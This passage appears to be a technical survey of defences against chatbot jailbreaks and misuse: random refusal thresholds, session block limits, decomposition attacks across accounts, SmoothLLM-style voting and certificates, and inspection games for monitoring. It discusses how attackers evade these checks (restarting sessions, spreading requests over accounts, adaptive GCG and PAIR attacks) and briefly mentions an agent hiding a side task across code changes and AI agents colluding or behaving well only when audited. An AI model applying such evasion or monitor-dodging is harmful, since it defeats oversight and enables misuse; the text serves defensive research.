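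Few probes are needed. With k attempts, the attacker can prepare 2ᵏ − 1 severities, from 0.135 up to just below 1, and search them by halving. The best choice makes each severity a constant multiple of the one before. For k of at least 2, and with a = 0.135, the expected harm of the most severe answer is then

a[1 + m(1 − a^(1/m))], where m = 2ᵏ − 2.

| Attempts | Total loss, fresh draws | Total loss, fixed draw |
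|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.603 |
| 3 | 0.651 | 0.663 |
| 4 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| 5 | 0.814 | 0.694 |
| 10 | 1.063 | 0.703 |

With two or three attempts, the fixed draw is worse for the defender. An answer shows that the threshold is high, so the attacker can ask for something more severe with a better chance of success, whereas with fresh draws an answer reveals nothing about the next threshold. With four or more attempts, the fixed draw is better for the defender because probing cannot raise the threshold.

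No mixture of thresholds can beat the best single threshold if the draw is fixed and attackers can probe it freely. Once attackers know the draw, they play the best response to it, so the defender's expected loss is an average of the individual thresholds' worst-case losses. That average is never lower than the smallest of those losses, which the defender can guarantee by always using the corresponding threshold. The same argument holds for filters or any other set of defences.

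This is consistent with the minimax theorem, because the value of 0.432 applies to an attacker who knows that 13.5% of accounts have a threshold of 1 but doesn't know which ones.

An attacker's partial knowledge of the draw can also hurt the defender badly. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if it is guarded and loses 2 if it is not. At targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 if the target is guarded and loses 1 if it is not. The best plan guards each of targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/3. The defender's expected payoff is then 0 wherever the attacker strikes.

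Now suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. If the defender always guards targets 1 and 2 together or 3 and 4 together, seeing target 1 reveals where both guards are, and the defender's expected payoff falls to −4/3. Spreading the same probabilities over all six pairs of targets raises it to −8/9. The best plan against this leak gives −1/3. It always guards target 1, so the attacker learns nothing from seeing it, and places the other guard at random. The game is easy to solve without leaks, but Xu and colleagues prove that with leaks a key step in the usual method of computing the best plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case of that step efficiently.

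A single threshold for a whole account is like guarding the targets in fixed pairs, because the reply to one request gives information about the others.

### A design that fixes its draw for each input

Ullah and Khojasteh's ADS-C protects classifiers from distillation, in which a competitor sends a model many inputs and trains a copy on the replies. The defence distorts the probabilities the classifier returns, but limits the distortion on each input so that the most likely class stays the same, which leaves users who read only that class unaffected. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, the defence cut the accuracy of a copy trained on the probabilities from 47.3% to 30.0%.

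Because of this guarantee, the attacker also knows that the top answer is always the classifier's real one. Ullah and Khojasteh therefore offer an optional version that removes the limit for a random share of inputs, which makes some top answers wrong. The random choice is made once for each input, from a fixed seed, so the same input is treated the same way every time.

They don't redraw the random choice for each query because an attacker could then send the same picture repeatedly and combine the replies to recover the undistorted answer. Fixed errors also do more damage to the copy, which learns them instead of averaging them out. The drawback is that an honest user who repeats a query that got a wrong answer will get the same wrong answer again, but they argue that this is better than answers that change from one query to the next.

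The random version gives little protection against an attacker who adapts. Lifting the limit on a tenth of inputs lowered the CIFAR-100 classifier's own accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. The attacker's best response was to ignore the probabilities and train only on the top answers, which gave a copy with 38.5% accuracy, compared with 47.0% when the limit always applied. The copy thus lost about 1.35 points for every point the defender lost. When the defence lifted the limit on half the inputs, the copy lost only 0.89 points for every point the defender lost. Ullah and Khojasteh leave the random version switched off by default.

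The argument about repetition covers only identical inputs. If changing one pixel produced a new random draw, an attacker could submit many near-copies of a picture and combine the replies.

### Ending the session

Limiting attempts does not require randomness. In the password game studied in *Gandalf the Red*, successful players often needed many prompts. Those who beat the hardest level of the general chatbot version with GPT-4 sent 87 on average. Filters had usually blocked some of these players' earlier attempts, and a defence that records those blocks can act on them.

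The researchers tested a rule that ends a session after a set number of blocked prompts. They selected successful sessions in which the final prompt had got past every filter, then ran all the prompts in those sessions through the filters again. With the combined defence and a limit of three blocks, the rule stopped 75% of these attacks.

The 75% figure comes from replaying old sessions, in which players had no reason to avoid being blocked. An attacker who knew the limit could stop after two blocks and start a new session. The figure therefore best describes the effect on attackers who don't adapt to the limit or can't easily start again.

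The study measures the cost to honest users by the session completion rate, the share of honest sessions that the rule does not end. If the filters wrongly flag each honest prompt with probability f, independently, a session of L prompts survives a limit of T blocks with probability

Σ C(L, k) fᵏ(1 − f)^(L − k), summed over k from 0 to T − 1,

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of L. The researchers averaged this over session lengths. They had only single honest prompts, so they assumed that honest sessions were as long as the attackers' sessions.

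The result depends heavily on what honest users ask. With GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly flagged 1.9% of ordinary prompts, but 26.3% of a small set of borderline prompts that the researchers wrote to resemble attacks, such as a request to convert the word "BINGO" to base64. With a limit of three, the formula implies that a ten-prompt session ends early less than 0.1% of the time if the prompts are ordinary and 51% of the time if they are borderline. When the researchers gave security a weight of 60% and session completion 40%, the best limit for the borderline prompts was two.

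Counting blocks per account instead of per session would make it harder for an attacker to start again, but would catch more honest users. At a false-positive rate of 1.9%, someone who sends 100 ordinary prompts has a 30% chance of at least three blocks. This assumes that false positives are independent, which is optimistic, since someone who works in computer security will probably trigger the same filter repeatedly. The count would have to expire or allow for how much a person uses the system.

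Random refusal works badly with such a limit. The optimal one-attempt mixture in the threshold game refuses 59% of honest requests. If those refusals counted towards a limit of three, nearly 99% of honest sessions with ten requests would end early. A block by a good filter is much stronger evidence that the user may be an attacker than a random refusal is, so a limit should count the filter's flags and exclude refusals that depended on the random draw.

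Random refusal helps little even under a strict limit on attempts, because two attempts are enough to make it worse than blocking everything, whether the random choice is redrawn for each attempt or kept fixed.

### Harmful tasks split over several requests

Neither a threshold nor a count of blocked prompts will stop an attacker whose requests all look harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who used a model to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which many honest applicants also want. The company had to compare many sequences of requests to detect this misuse.

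In October 2026, La Malfa and colleagues proved a limit on what a defender without memory can do. Suppose the same prompt is a useful question in one conversation and the last missing piece of a harmful task in another. A defender that sees only the current prompt must treat both the same way. If it answers with any positive probability, the attack sometimes succeeds, and if it never answers, it fails the honest user. Randomising only changes how often each failure happens. Seeing the last ten or hundred prompts doesn't solve the problem in general, because the request that reveals the harmful task may have come earlier.

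A defender that keeps a suitable record can avoid both failures. La Malfa and colleagues call the record-keeper a watchman. After each prompt it updates a summary of the conversation, and the defender refuses whenever answering now could lead to harm even if it refused everything afterwards. This guarantees that no attack succeeds, and that the defender still gives useful answers to honest users, under four conditions:

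- The summary never confuses a situation in which answering is safe with one in which it is not.
- Refusing every request never causes harm.
- Whenever an honest user needs an answer, giving it is safe.
- If several honest conversations lead to the same summary and the same prompt, one answer is useful in all of them.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. It fails if an honest user needs the same combination of answers as an attacker, as a security tester might, because memory of past requests cannot distinguish two people who have asked for exactly the same things.

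The record can be small. For a task with m relevant fragments, the watchman may have to distinguish 2ᵐ situations, but it can do so with m bits, one for each fragment. Recognising a harmful combination may be much harder. If the watchman has stored N items and can only ask whether a given subset, together with the new prompt, is harmful, it may need 2ᴺ questions. If adding items can never make a harmful set harmless, one question about all N items and the new prompt is enough.

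If a monitor wrongly labels a dangerous situation as safe with probability at most δ on each turn, the chance of failure over N turns is at most Nδ. With δ at 1% and 20 turns, the bound is 20%. The error rate must stay below δ even in the worst case. A low average error rate on ordinary conversations does not establish this, because an attacker can aim for the rare situations that the monitor misses.

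In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) built a monitor with a similar memory. It keeps a checklist of capabilities for each user, such as a fake login page or code that sends email, and ticks off each one the user obtains. It raises a flag once the user has a set share of the components of a known attack. Ticks are permanent, so an attacker can't dilute the evidence with harmless sessions or push it out of memory with repeated requests.

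Their tests also show how much a new session can help an attacker. Across nine models and two harmful projects, the average success rate was 18.7% when all the steps were in a single prompt, 26% when they were in one conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own session. Splitting the task did not meaningfully help against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

A longer history helps little if the monitor doesn't accumulate the right evidence from it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a study of an agent that spread a hidden side task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that were just given more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicious steps caught it.

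### Attackers with many accounts

Magnet assumes that each attacker uses only one account. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study attackers who spread their requests over accounts that the company can't connect. The paper considers steps that honest users also request, and assumes that nothing in the text or the account distinguishes attackers from honest users.

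If the attacker has one attempt at each step, the best defence in the model is to toss one weighted coin for the attacker's whole campaign and, if it comes up heads, block one necessary step of every harmful task. Tossing a separate coin for each task would protect less, because the attacker might need only one task to succeed. The attacker's success rate falls in proportion to the number of honest requests the defender is willing to block. In one test with equal numbers of honest and harmful requests for each step, stopping every attack meant blocking a quarter of the honest requests.

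Retries remove even this trade-off, because for any fixed, low rate of wrongful blocks, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of retries grows. In the experiments, an attacker who learned from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a single approach. The defender can't learn from the same results, because it can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or an honest user.

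None of the policies that Sun and colleagues tested both stopped the attacks and kept wrongful blocks of these shared requests to 1%. If honest users kept the same recognisable accounts while attackers used new ones, a defender could stop a single attempt by being stricter with new accounts. But an attacker who can retry may switch to an older account. A limit on attempts therefore needs either reliable evidence linking accounts to people or a real penalty for each further attempt, such as the loss of an account that is hard to replace.

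## Perturbing the prompt at random and taking a vote

A company that can't tell which requests come from the same attacker can still take many random draws for each request and combine them. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomised smoothing from images to chatbots in this way. Alotaibi and Ahmed's four-copy majority vote used the same approach.

Unlike a mixed strategy, a vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt becomes more predictable as the system adds copies, because the random draws only estimate how often an altered copy gets a harmful answer.

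### How SmoothLLM works

Robey and colleagues had a particular attack in mind. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches automatically for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply when it follows a harmful request. Changing a few of these characters at random usually breaks the attack. The defence has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and alter a fixed percentage of the characters in each, for example by swapping them for random ones.
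2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge mark each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the others.

If a judge could reliably recognise harmful answers, the system could withhold them without a vote. But some judges only search for standard refusal phrases, so they label any answer without one a "jailbreak", including a good answer to an honest question. With such a judge, the vote determines whether the system answers or refuses.

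Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. With random swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. The defence multiplies the computation by the number of copies. It also garbles honest prompts. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### When voting helps

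Let p be the probability that one altered copy draws a harmful answer, independently of the others. A particular set of j copies draws harmful answers, and the rest do not, with probability pʲ(1 − p)^(N − j). There are C(N, j) ways to choose the set, and the attack wins the vote if j is more than half of N. It therefore succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, j) pʲ(1 − p)^(N − j), summed over all j greater than N/2.

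With ten copies, the attack has to succeed on at least six. If it succeeds on each copy with probability p = 0.3, the probability of this is 0.047. If p is 0.7, it is 0.850.

| Copies | Attack success if p = 0.3 | Attack success if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.0009% | 99.998% |

Voting helps whichever side is already ahead. With ten copies the break-even point is about 0.58 rather than 0.5, because the defender wins ties.

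With very many copies, the system in effect follows a fixed rule of answering if p is above one half and refusing otherwise. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues replaced random image classifiers with fixed rules of the same kind. The vote also limits what an attacker gains by resending a prompt. At p = 0.3, ten attempts succeed at least once 38% of the time against ten copies, but less than 0.01% of the time against a hundred. An adaptive attacker will instead look for a prompt with p above one half, and extra copies make the defence worse against such a prompt.

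### What SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes

Robey and colleagues proved a guarantee for attacks that are "k-unstable", meaning that they fail exactly when at least k characters of the suffix have changed. The chance that a copy is safe is then the chance that enough of the random changes land in the suffix. If the prompt has m characters, s of them in the suffix, and the system picks M characters to change, then i of them fall in the suffix with probability

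C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M).

Summing this over all i ≥ k gives the probability α that a copy is safe, apart from a small correction for random characters that happen to match the originals. Substituting p = 1 − α into the voting formula gives the guarantee.

The assumption rarely holds. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how GCG's success on Llama 2 declined as they swapped more characters of the suffix. It followed the curve 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which levels off at 1.3% and never reaches zero. They therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters still succeeds with probability at most ε. This gives

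α ≥ (1 − ε) × (probability that at least k changes fall in the suffix).

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the system changes 24. They set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. At least six changes land in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.929. They suggest ten copies for a 95% chance of stopping the attack, but by their formula two are enough, because the attack would have to succeed on both, which happens at most about 0.5% of the time.

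That seems too optimistic, probably because of the value used for ε. The formula needs an ε that holds for each attack prompt, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from success rates averaged over many prompts. If the 5% average came from one prompt in twenty that still worked after every alteration, the vote would fail on that prompt whether it used ten copies or a thousand. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the altered copies. An attacker who searched for suffixes that still work after alteration could raise ε.

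### Certificates for every small edit

A stronger kind of certificate, like those for images, covers every edit up to a certain size, measured here in tokens. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) computed such certificates for detectors, which score a request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

The argument is simplest for random masking. Suppose the system hides each token with probability β, averages the detector's score over many random masks, and blocks the request if the average is at least τ. Let A be the average score of a harmful request before the attack. The attacker now replaces d tokens. With probability βᵈ the mask hides all of them, and the detector then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. All the other masks together contributed at most 1 − βᵈ to A, so the average score after the attack is at least

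A − (1 − βᵈ).

This can never exceed βᵈ. With β = 0.1, as in Chen and colleagues' main test, the guaranteed score is at most 0.1 against a one-token attack and 0.01 against a two-token attack. A majority vote, with τ = 0.5, would therefore get no certificate even against a single replaced token. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.000046. For a detector that only answers yes or no, this means blocking a request if as few as about one in 22,000 altered copies looks harmful, which is much closer to "block on any alarm" than to a majority vote. They chose τ using harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. They also needed a million altered copies of each request to estimate its average score.

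The certificates are small. For a GPT-4o detector given randomly replaced tokens instead of masks, the average certificate covered 2.02 replaced tokens, and with SmoothLLM's random character changes it covered 3.84 characters. Chen and colleagues also ran a separate test in which they padded each request and altered everything after its first ten tokens, as a defender might if expecting a suffix. The average certificate for a Llama 3 detector was then 6.41 tokens. The certificates don't cover inserted or deleted tokens, and they apply to the detector, not to the chatbot's answers.

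Better mathematics would not extend the certificates for these short requests much further, because a few edits can change what a request means. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an editor would have to remove before each request stopped being harmful. The average was just over three, so a detector that agreed with human judgement could have an average certificate of at most 2.12 tokens. GPT-4o's average of 2.02 is already close to that limit.

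Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, kept the majority vote. Their system shows the model k randomly chosen tokens from the request's n, and they fine-tuned the model to recognise harmful requests from such fragments. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on benign requests, compared with 74.3% for character-level methods.

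The condition in Cheng and colleagues' certificate is too weak, though. If the attacker edits R tokens, a random selection avoids all of them with probability P₀ = C(n − R, k)/C(n, k). By the same argument as for masking, the majority is safe if A − (1 − P₀) is above one half, or A + P₀ > 3/2, where A is now the share of selections that the model judges correctly. Their condition is equivalent to A + P₀ > 1. Suppose a request has 20 tokens, the system shows ten at a time, and A is 0.99. Their condition certifies the request against five edits, but 98.4% of the selections would then contain an edited token, and the model could misjudge all of those. The corrected condition doesn't certify even one edit. With five tokens shown at a time, it would certify two edits if the model could still judge 99% of such short fragments correctly. The error doesn't affect the measured attack rates.

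### Stronger attacks on the vote

A certificate gives a lower limit on robustness, and an attack gives an upper limit. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG, optimised against a simplified stand-in for SmoothLLM, and found it no stronger than ordinary GCG. Chen and colleagues built an attack that runs the complete defence at every step and searches by trial and error instead of following gradients. It succeeded on almost every request against nearly every deterministic defence they tested, but SmoothLLM still refused 62–68% of requests, depending on the model.

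That means the attack got past SmoothLLM on 32–38% of requests, compared with less than 1% in the original experiments. The true figure could be lower, because Chen and colleagues' judge checks only for refusal phrases. Robey and colleagues noticed that heavily altered prompts sometimes get the reply that the words make no sense, which several automated judges count as a jailbreak.

The true figure could also be higher. Chen and colleagues argue that randomness may have disrupted the attacker's search without removing the weaknesses the attacker was looking for, as happened with the early random defences for images. The attacker could also add 20 tokens, enough to turn a harmful request into one that a detector should classify as harmless. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the 62–68% as a loose upper limit. Robey and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2025 and changed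 the claim in the abstract from the state of the art to "improved robustness".

### Repairing the altered prompts

Later versions are meant to make the alterations less damaging to honest users. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced random character changes with changes that keep the meaning, such as paraphrasing. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. Its system alters characters or words at random, then repairs each copy by correcting its spelling, translating it or rewriting it. If most of the repaired copies get an answer, the system answers the original question, so honest users don't receive a reply to a garbled one.

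Lin and colleagues tested the defences against GCG and two attacks that produce fluent text, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. PAIR uses a second language model to revise the prompt, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines several jailbreak strategies. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna. In the "adapted" column, PAIR was run directly against the defended model. The last column gives the share of ordinary prompts whose instructions the model followed.

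| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | PAIR, adapted | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 12% | 19.3% |

Repairing the prompts clearly helps honest users and also helps against the attacks, though semantic smoothing alone achieves most of the improvement on PAIR. On the other three models, the adapted attack succeeded against disrupt-and-rectify on 2% of requests (Llama 2), 12% (Qwen2.5) and 16% (GPT-3.5). Erase-and-check, which systematically searches parts of the prompt for harmful content without randomness, was the strongest defence against PAIR, but it hurt honest users about as much as SmoothLLM did.

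The vote itself contributed little against GCG, because altering the prompt had already broken most of the attacks. On Llama 2, reducing the number of copies from ten to two raised attack success from at most 0.8% to at most 1.0% and cut the running time from 7.7 seconds to 1.6.

Lin and colleagues adapted only PAIR to their defence, arguing that GCG needs gradients, which the defence doesn't provide. Chen and colleagues' attack doesn't need gradients, and restoring them made it weaker in their tests. An adapted token-level attack on disrupt-and-rectify is therefore possible, and the 0% for GCG doesn't measure how well the defence would withstand one.

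The "guarantee" in the title is a condition on α, the probability that a single altered copy draws a refusal. The vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, α must be at least 0.887. The exact voting formula requires only about 0.70, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that any particular attack meets the condition. PAIR got past the vote on a fifth of the requests to Vicuna, so the condition evidently didn't hold for some of them.

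### Replacing fresh draws with fixed ones

The vote depends on an average over random alterations, not on the attacker being unable to predict them, so the defender can draw the alterations once and reuse them for every request. The derandomisation theorem in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* gives the number of draws needed.

Suppose the attacker can choose among K versions of a request, and each version fails on at least a share 1/2 + η of all possible random draws. The defender makes t draws and fixes them. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample can stray from the true average, implies that a given version wins the fixed vote with probability at most e^(−2η²t). The probability that any of the K versions wins is therefore at most K × e^(−2η²t). To keep this below δ, the defender needs

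t ≥ ln(K/δ)/(2η²).

The published theorem has a factor of 100 in place of 1/2, but the number of draws grows with the logarithm of K either way. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. If η is 0.2 and δ is 1%, about 2,900 fixed draws are enough with the factor of 1/2. Lengthening the suffix by one token multiplies the number of attacks by 100,000 but adds only 144 draws.

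Running a chatbot 2,900 times for each request would be far too expensive, so the theorem is mostly useful for understanding the role of randomness. With high probability, the fixed draws defeat every attack in the set at once, so they work even if the attacker knows them, and unpredictability adds almost nothing to this kind of defence.

A small experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs is consistent with the theorem. Under a PGD attack, a vote among eleven networks with fixed random filters had 63.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. But the fixed networks were trained with the same filters they used in the test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the draws.

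### Attacks that rephrase the whole request

A certificate that covers two replaced tokens provides almost no guarantee against an attacker who rewrites the request. A paraphrase can change nearly every token while keeping the harmful meaning, which puts it far outside the certified range. The proof no longer applies there, although the attack may still fail. Chen and colleagues suggest that future certificates may have to measure distance by meaning instead of by the number of tokens changed.

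Experiments show that random edits defend poorly against rephrasing. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that as they altered more characters, PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, using ten copies with a tenth of the characters altered reduced GCG's success rate from 95% to between 3% and 10%, but PAIR's only from 98% to between 72% and 78%. Altering words instead of characters reduced PAIR's to 50–60%. A persuasive story still works despite a few typing errors, so p probably stays above one half for many of these prompts. In that case, adding more copies would help the attacker.

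The derandomisation theorem could in principle cover rephrasing. When η is 0.2, the formula requires only about 144,000 fixed draws to cover all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of up to 1,000 tokens. But the theorem also requires every harmful rephrasing to fail on at least 70% of the random draws, and PAIR's results suggest that many fail less often than that.

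## Random monitoring and the risk of being caught

A jailbreaker caught by a random check can lose their whole account, whereas a random refusal blocks only one attempt. Game theorists have studied such checks since the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how game theorists later extended the theory to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

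### The inspection game

An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who could gain by breaking a rule. Here the inspectee is a user who decides whether to send a harmful request, and the inspector is a company that decides whether to check it. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. Suppose a harmful request gains the user g if nobody inspects it. If the company inspects it, the user gains nothing and loses L. Honest use counts as 0. If the company inspects with probability p, a harmful request is worth on average

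(1 − p)g − pL,

which is zero or less when

p ≥ g/(g + L).

With g = 1 and L = 9, inspecting 10% of requests is enough to deter an attacker. With L = 0, as for a throwaway account, no sampling rate below 100% is enough. An attacker who values the result far more than anything the company can take away is almost as hard to deter. If L is a tenth of g, the company has to inspect 91% of requests.

The formula applies only if an inspection also stops the harm. If reviewers read conversations only after the model has answered, an attacker who is caught still keeps g but incurs a penalty F, so the company needs p ≥ g/F. A penalty of 9 then requires a rate of 11%, which is only slightly higher. But if the penalty is smaller than g, even reviewing every conversation doesn't deter the attacker.

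Suppose an inspection costs the company c and an uninspected violation does harm H, which is greater than c. If users always complied, the company would save money by never inspecting, but then users would violate. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed. The company inspects at the rate g/(g + L), and users violate with probability c/H, the probability at which the company is indifferent between inspecting and not.

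In this equilibrium, a harsher penalty lowers the inspection rate but leaves the violation rate at c/H. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, trace this result to Tsebelis's work on criminal justice. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a game between a task-solving AI system and an auditor that checks it. The paradox depends on the inspector gaining nothing from the penalty. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model the inspector collects a fine, so a larger fine makes inspecting more attractive and reduces violations. An AI company earns nothing by banning people, so the paradox probably applies to it.

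### Announcing the rate

The company can escape the paradox by announcing its inspection rate and keeping to it, an arrangement called inspector leadership. The user in the example is indifferent between violating and complying at a rate of exactly 10% and strictly prefers complying at any higher rate, so announcing a rate just above 10% stops violations. Commitment also reduces the company's expected cost per request from c to about 0.1c, because the company inspects only about a tenth of requests, whereas without commitment it does no better in equilibrium than if it inspected them all. Harsher penalties now help, because they lower the rate the company has to announce.

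Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, credits Michael Maschler with the following idea. The inspector commits to using something like a roulette wheel to choose whether to inspect, and spins it at the same moment as the inspectee acts. The probability of inspection is public and verifiable, but nobody knows the result in advance.

Von Neumann's theorem does not explain why the announcement helps. In a zero-sum game, a player neither gains nor loses by revealing an optimal mixed strategy. The inspection game is not zero-sum, because both sides prefer compliance to a violation that the company catches. If the user complies, the user keeps the account and the company has no attack to deal with. The theorem does give the inspection rate: if we consider only the attacker's payoffs, inspecting 10% of requests minimises the attacker's maximum payoff.

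A commitment to inspect is difficult to keep because once everyone complies, every inspection is a waste of money, and the company has a reason to cut back quietly. If users suspect that, they will go back to violating some of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* points to a partial solution from economics, in which a separate supervisor with its own rewards does the monitoring. That can restore commitment, but it also creates an opportunity for collusion.

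A limited budget of inspections creates another problem if users can tell when it has run out. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections, fewer than the number of periods, and the inspectee sees each one. With ten periods, one inspection and a penalty of nine times the gain from a violation, the inspector should inspect in each of the first nine periods with probability 1/19 and in the last with probability 10/19. An inspectee who knows this complies until the inspection has happened and then violates in every remaining period, for an average of 2.4 violations. A company can avoid this by deciding independently at random whether to read each request and not revealing which ones it has read.

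Von Stengel also shows that the inspector does not need to know about the violations it has missed. If the penalty is always the same multiple of the gain, the best inspection probability depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. This is convenient for a monitor, which has no information about the requests it skipped.

### Repetition now favours the defender

If one detection ends the attack, a company that samples 10% of requests catches an attacker who makes 30 attempts with probability

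1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%.

This is the formula that undermined random refusal, with the roles exchanged: now the defender is the one who needs only a single success.

Auditors rely on the same arithmetic. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. One audit finds a given deficiency with probability 0.32, and three annual audits find it with probability 0.686, if the auditor's misses are independent from year to year.

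The attacker may get what they want before the detection comes, however. Suppose each uninspected attempt succeeds with probability s, and an inspection both blocks the answer and ends the attack. Each attempt then ends in detection with probability p and in success with probability (1 − p)s. Otherwise the attacker tries again and faces the same odds, so the probability of succeeding first is

(1 − p)s / (p + (1 − p)s).

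| Success rate per uninspected attempt, s | Attacker succeeds first, sampling 1% | Attacker succeeds first, sampling 10% | Sampling rate that deters if g = 1 and L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 47% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 82% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 10% |

The last column comes from replacing g with the expected gain sg in the deterrence formula. It holds for an attacker who tries once and for one who persists until success or detection. The persistent attacker's expected payoff is

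((1 − p)sg − pL) / (p + (1 − p)s),

and its sign depends only on the numerator, which is the value of a single attempt. If one attempt isn't worth the risk, neither is a series of them. Random refusal has no such property.

Sampling can therefore work by stopping attackers or by deterring them. When s is 0.01, a 10% sample stops 92% of attackers, including those who don't mind losing their accounts. When s is 0.5, it stops only 18%, so the company has to rely on deterrence. Random monitoring is thus a poor last line of defence against someone who needs only one answer to cause a catastrophe and has little to lose. A model's own refusals make monitoring more effective by lowering s.

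Slow reviews make the attacker much more likely to succeed. Suppose the monitor doesn't block anything, p is 0.1, and s is 0.01. If the company closes the account immediately after the first sampled attempt, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time. If the account can send another 50 requests before anyone acts on the review, that rises to 45%.

The calculation also assumes that closing an account ends the attack. An attacker with ten accounts, each with the original 8% chance of success, has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. Session limits have the same weakness.

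### Missed detections and false alarms

So far, every inspection of a harmful request has detected the harm. If an inspection detects it only with probability λ, the effective sampling rate is λp, and the break-even rate becomes

g/(λ(g + L)),

as in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model. With λ = 0.8, the company in the example has to inspect 12.5% of requests instead of 10%. At a sampling rate of 10%, it catches an attacker within 30 attempts 92% of the time. If λ is below 10%, even inspecting everything won't deter.

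These figures assume that the inspector's misses are independent. If the inspector always overlooks a certain disguise, an attacker who uses it can send 30 or 3,000 requests without being caught. An adaptive attacker will look for such a disguise, so an average detection rate overstates the protection from repeated checks.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, measured both kinds of error. They took conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot and fed each one turn by turn to Llama Guard, an open guard classifier. The monitor raised an alarm as soon as the estimated probability that the conversation was safe fell below a threshold. It caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations. On another dataset, the same kind of monitor caught nearly all of them using a checker trained on examples from that dataset.

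Schirmer and colleagues chose the threshold from labelled examples to keep the false-alarm rate below a set limit. The method guarantees this, on average or with high probability, if the examples resemble live traffic. That is a reasonable assumption for honest users, who have no reason to adapt to the monitor. The method can also limit missed detections, but that guarantee is much less reliable because attackers do adapt.

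False alarms accumulate over repeated checks just as detections do. Suppose reviewers inspect a random 10% of requests and wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones they inspect. An honest user who sends 100 requests then has a 9.5% chance of at least one flag. If one request in a thousand is harmful and reviewers flag 80% of the harmful requests they inspect, only about 7% of all flags are correct. A company that closed accounts after a single flag would mostly close the accounts of honest users.

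A second reviewer could confirm each flag before a penalty is imposed, but this also lets more attackers through. If each reviewer independently recognises 80% of harmful requests, the combined detection rate is 64% and the break-even sampling rate rises to 15.6%. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests a graded response for groups of AI agents that might collude: closer scrutiny after a weak flag, restrictions after a stronger one, and sanctions only when confidence is high. It combines random audits with audits triggered by suspicious activity, so that the agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect a check.

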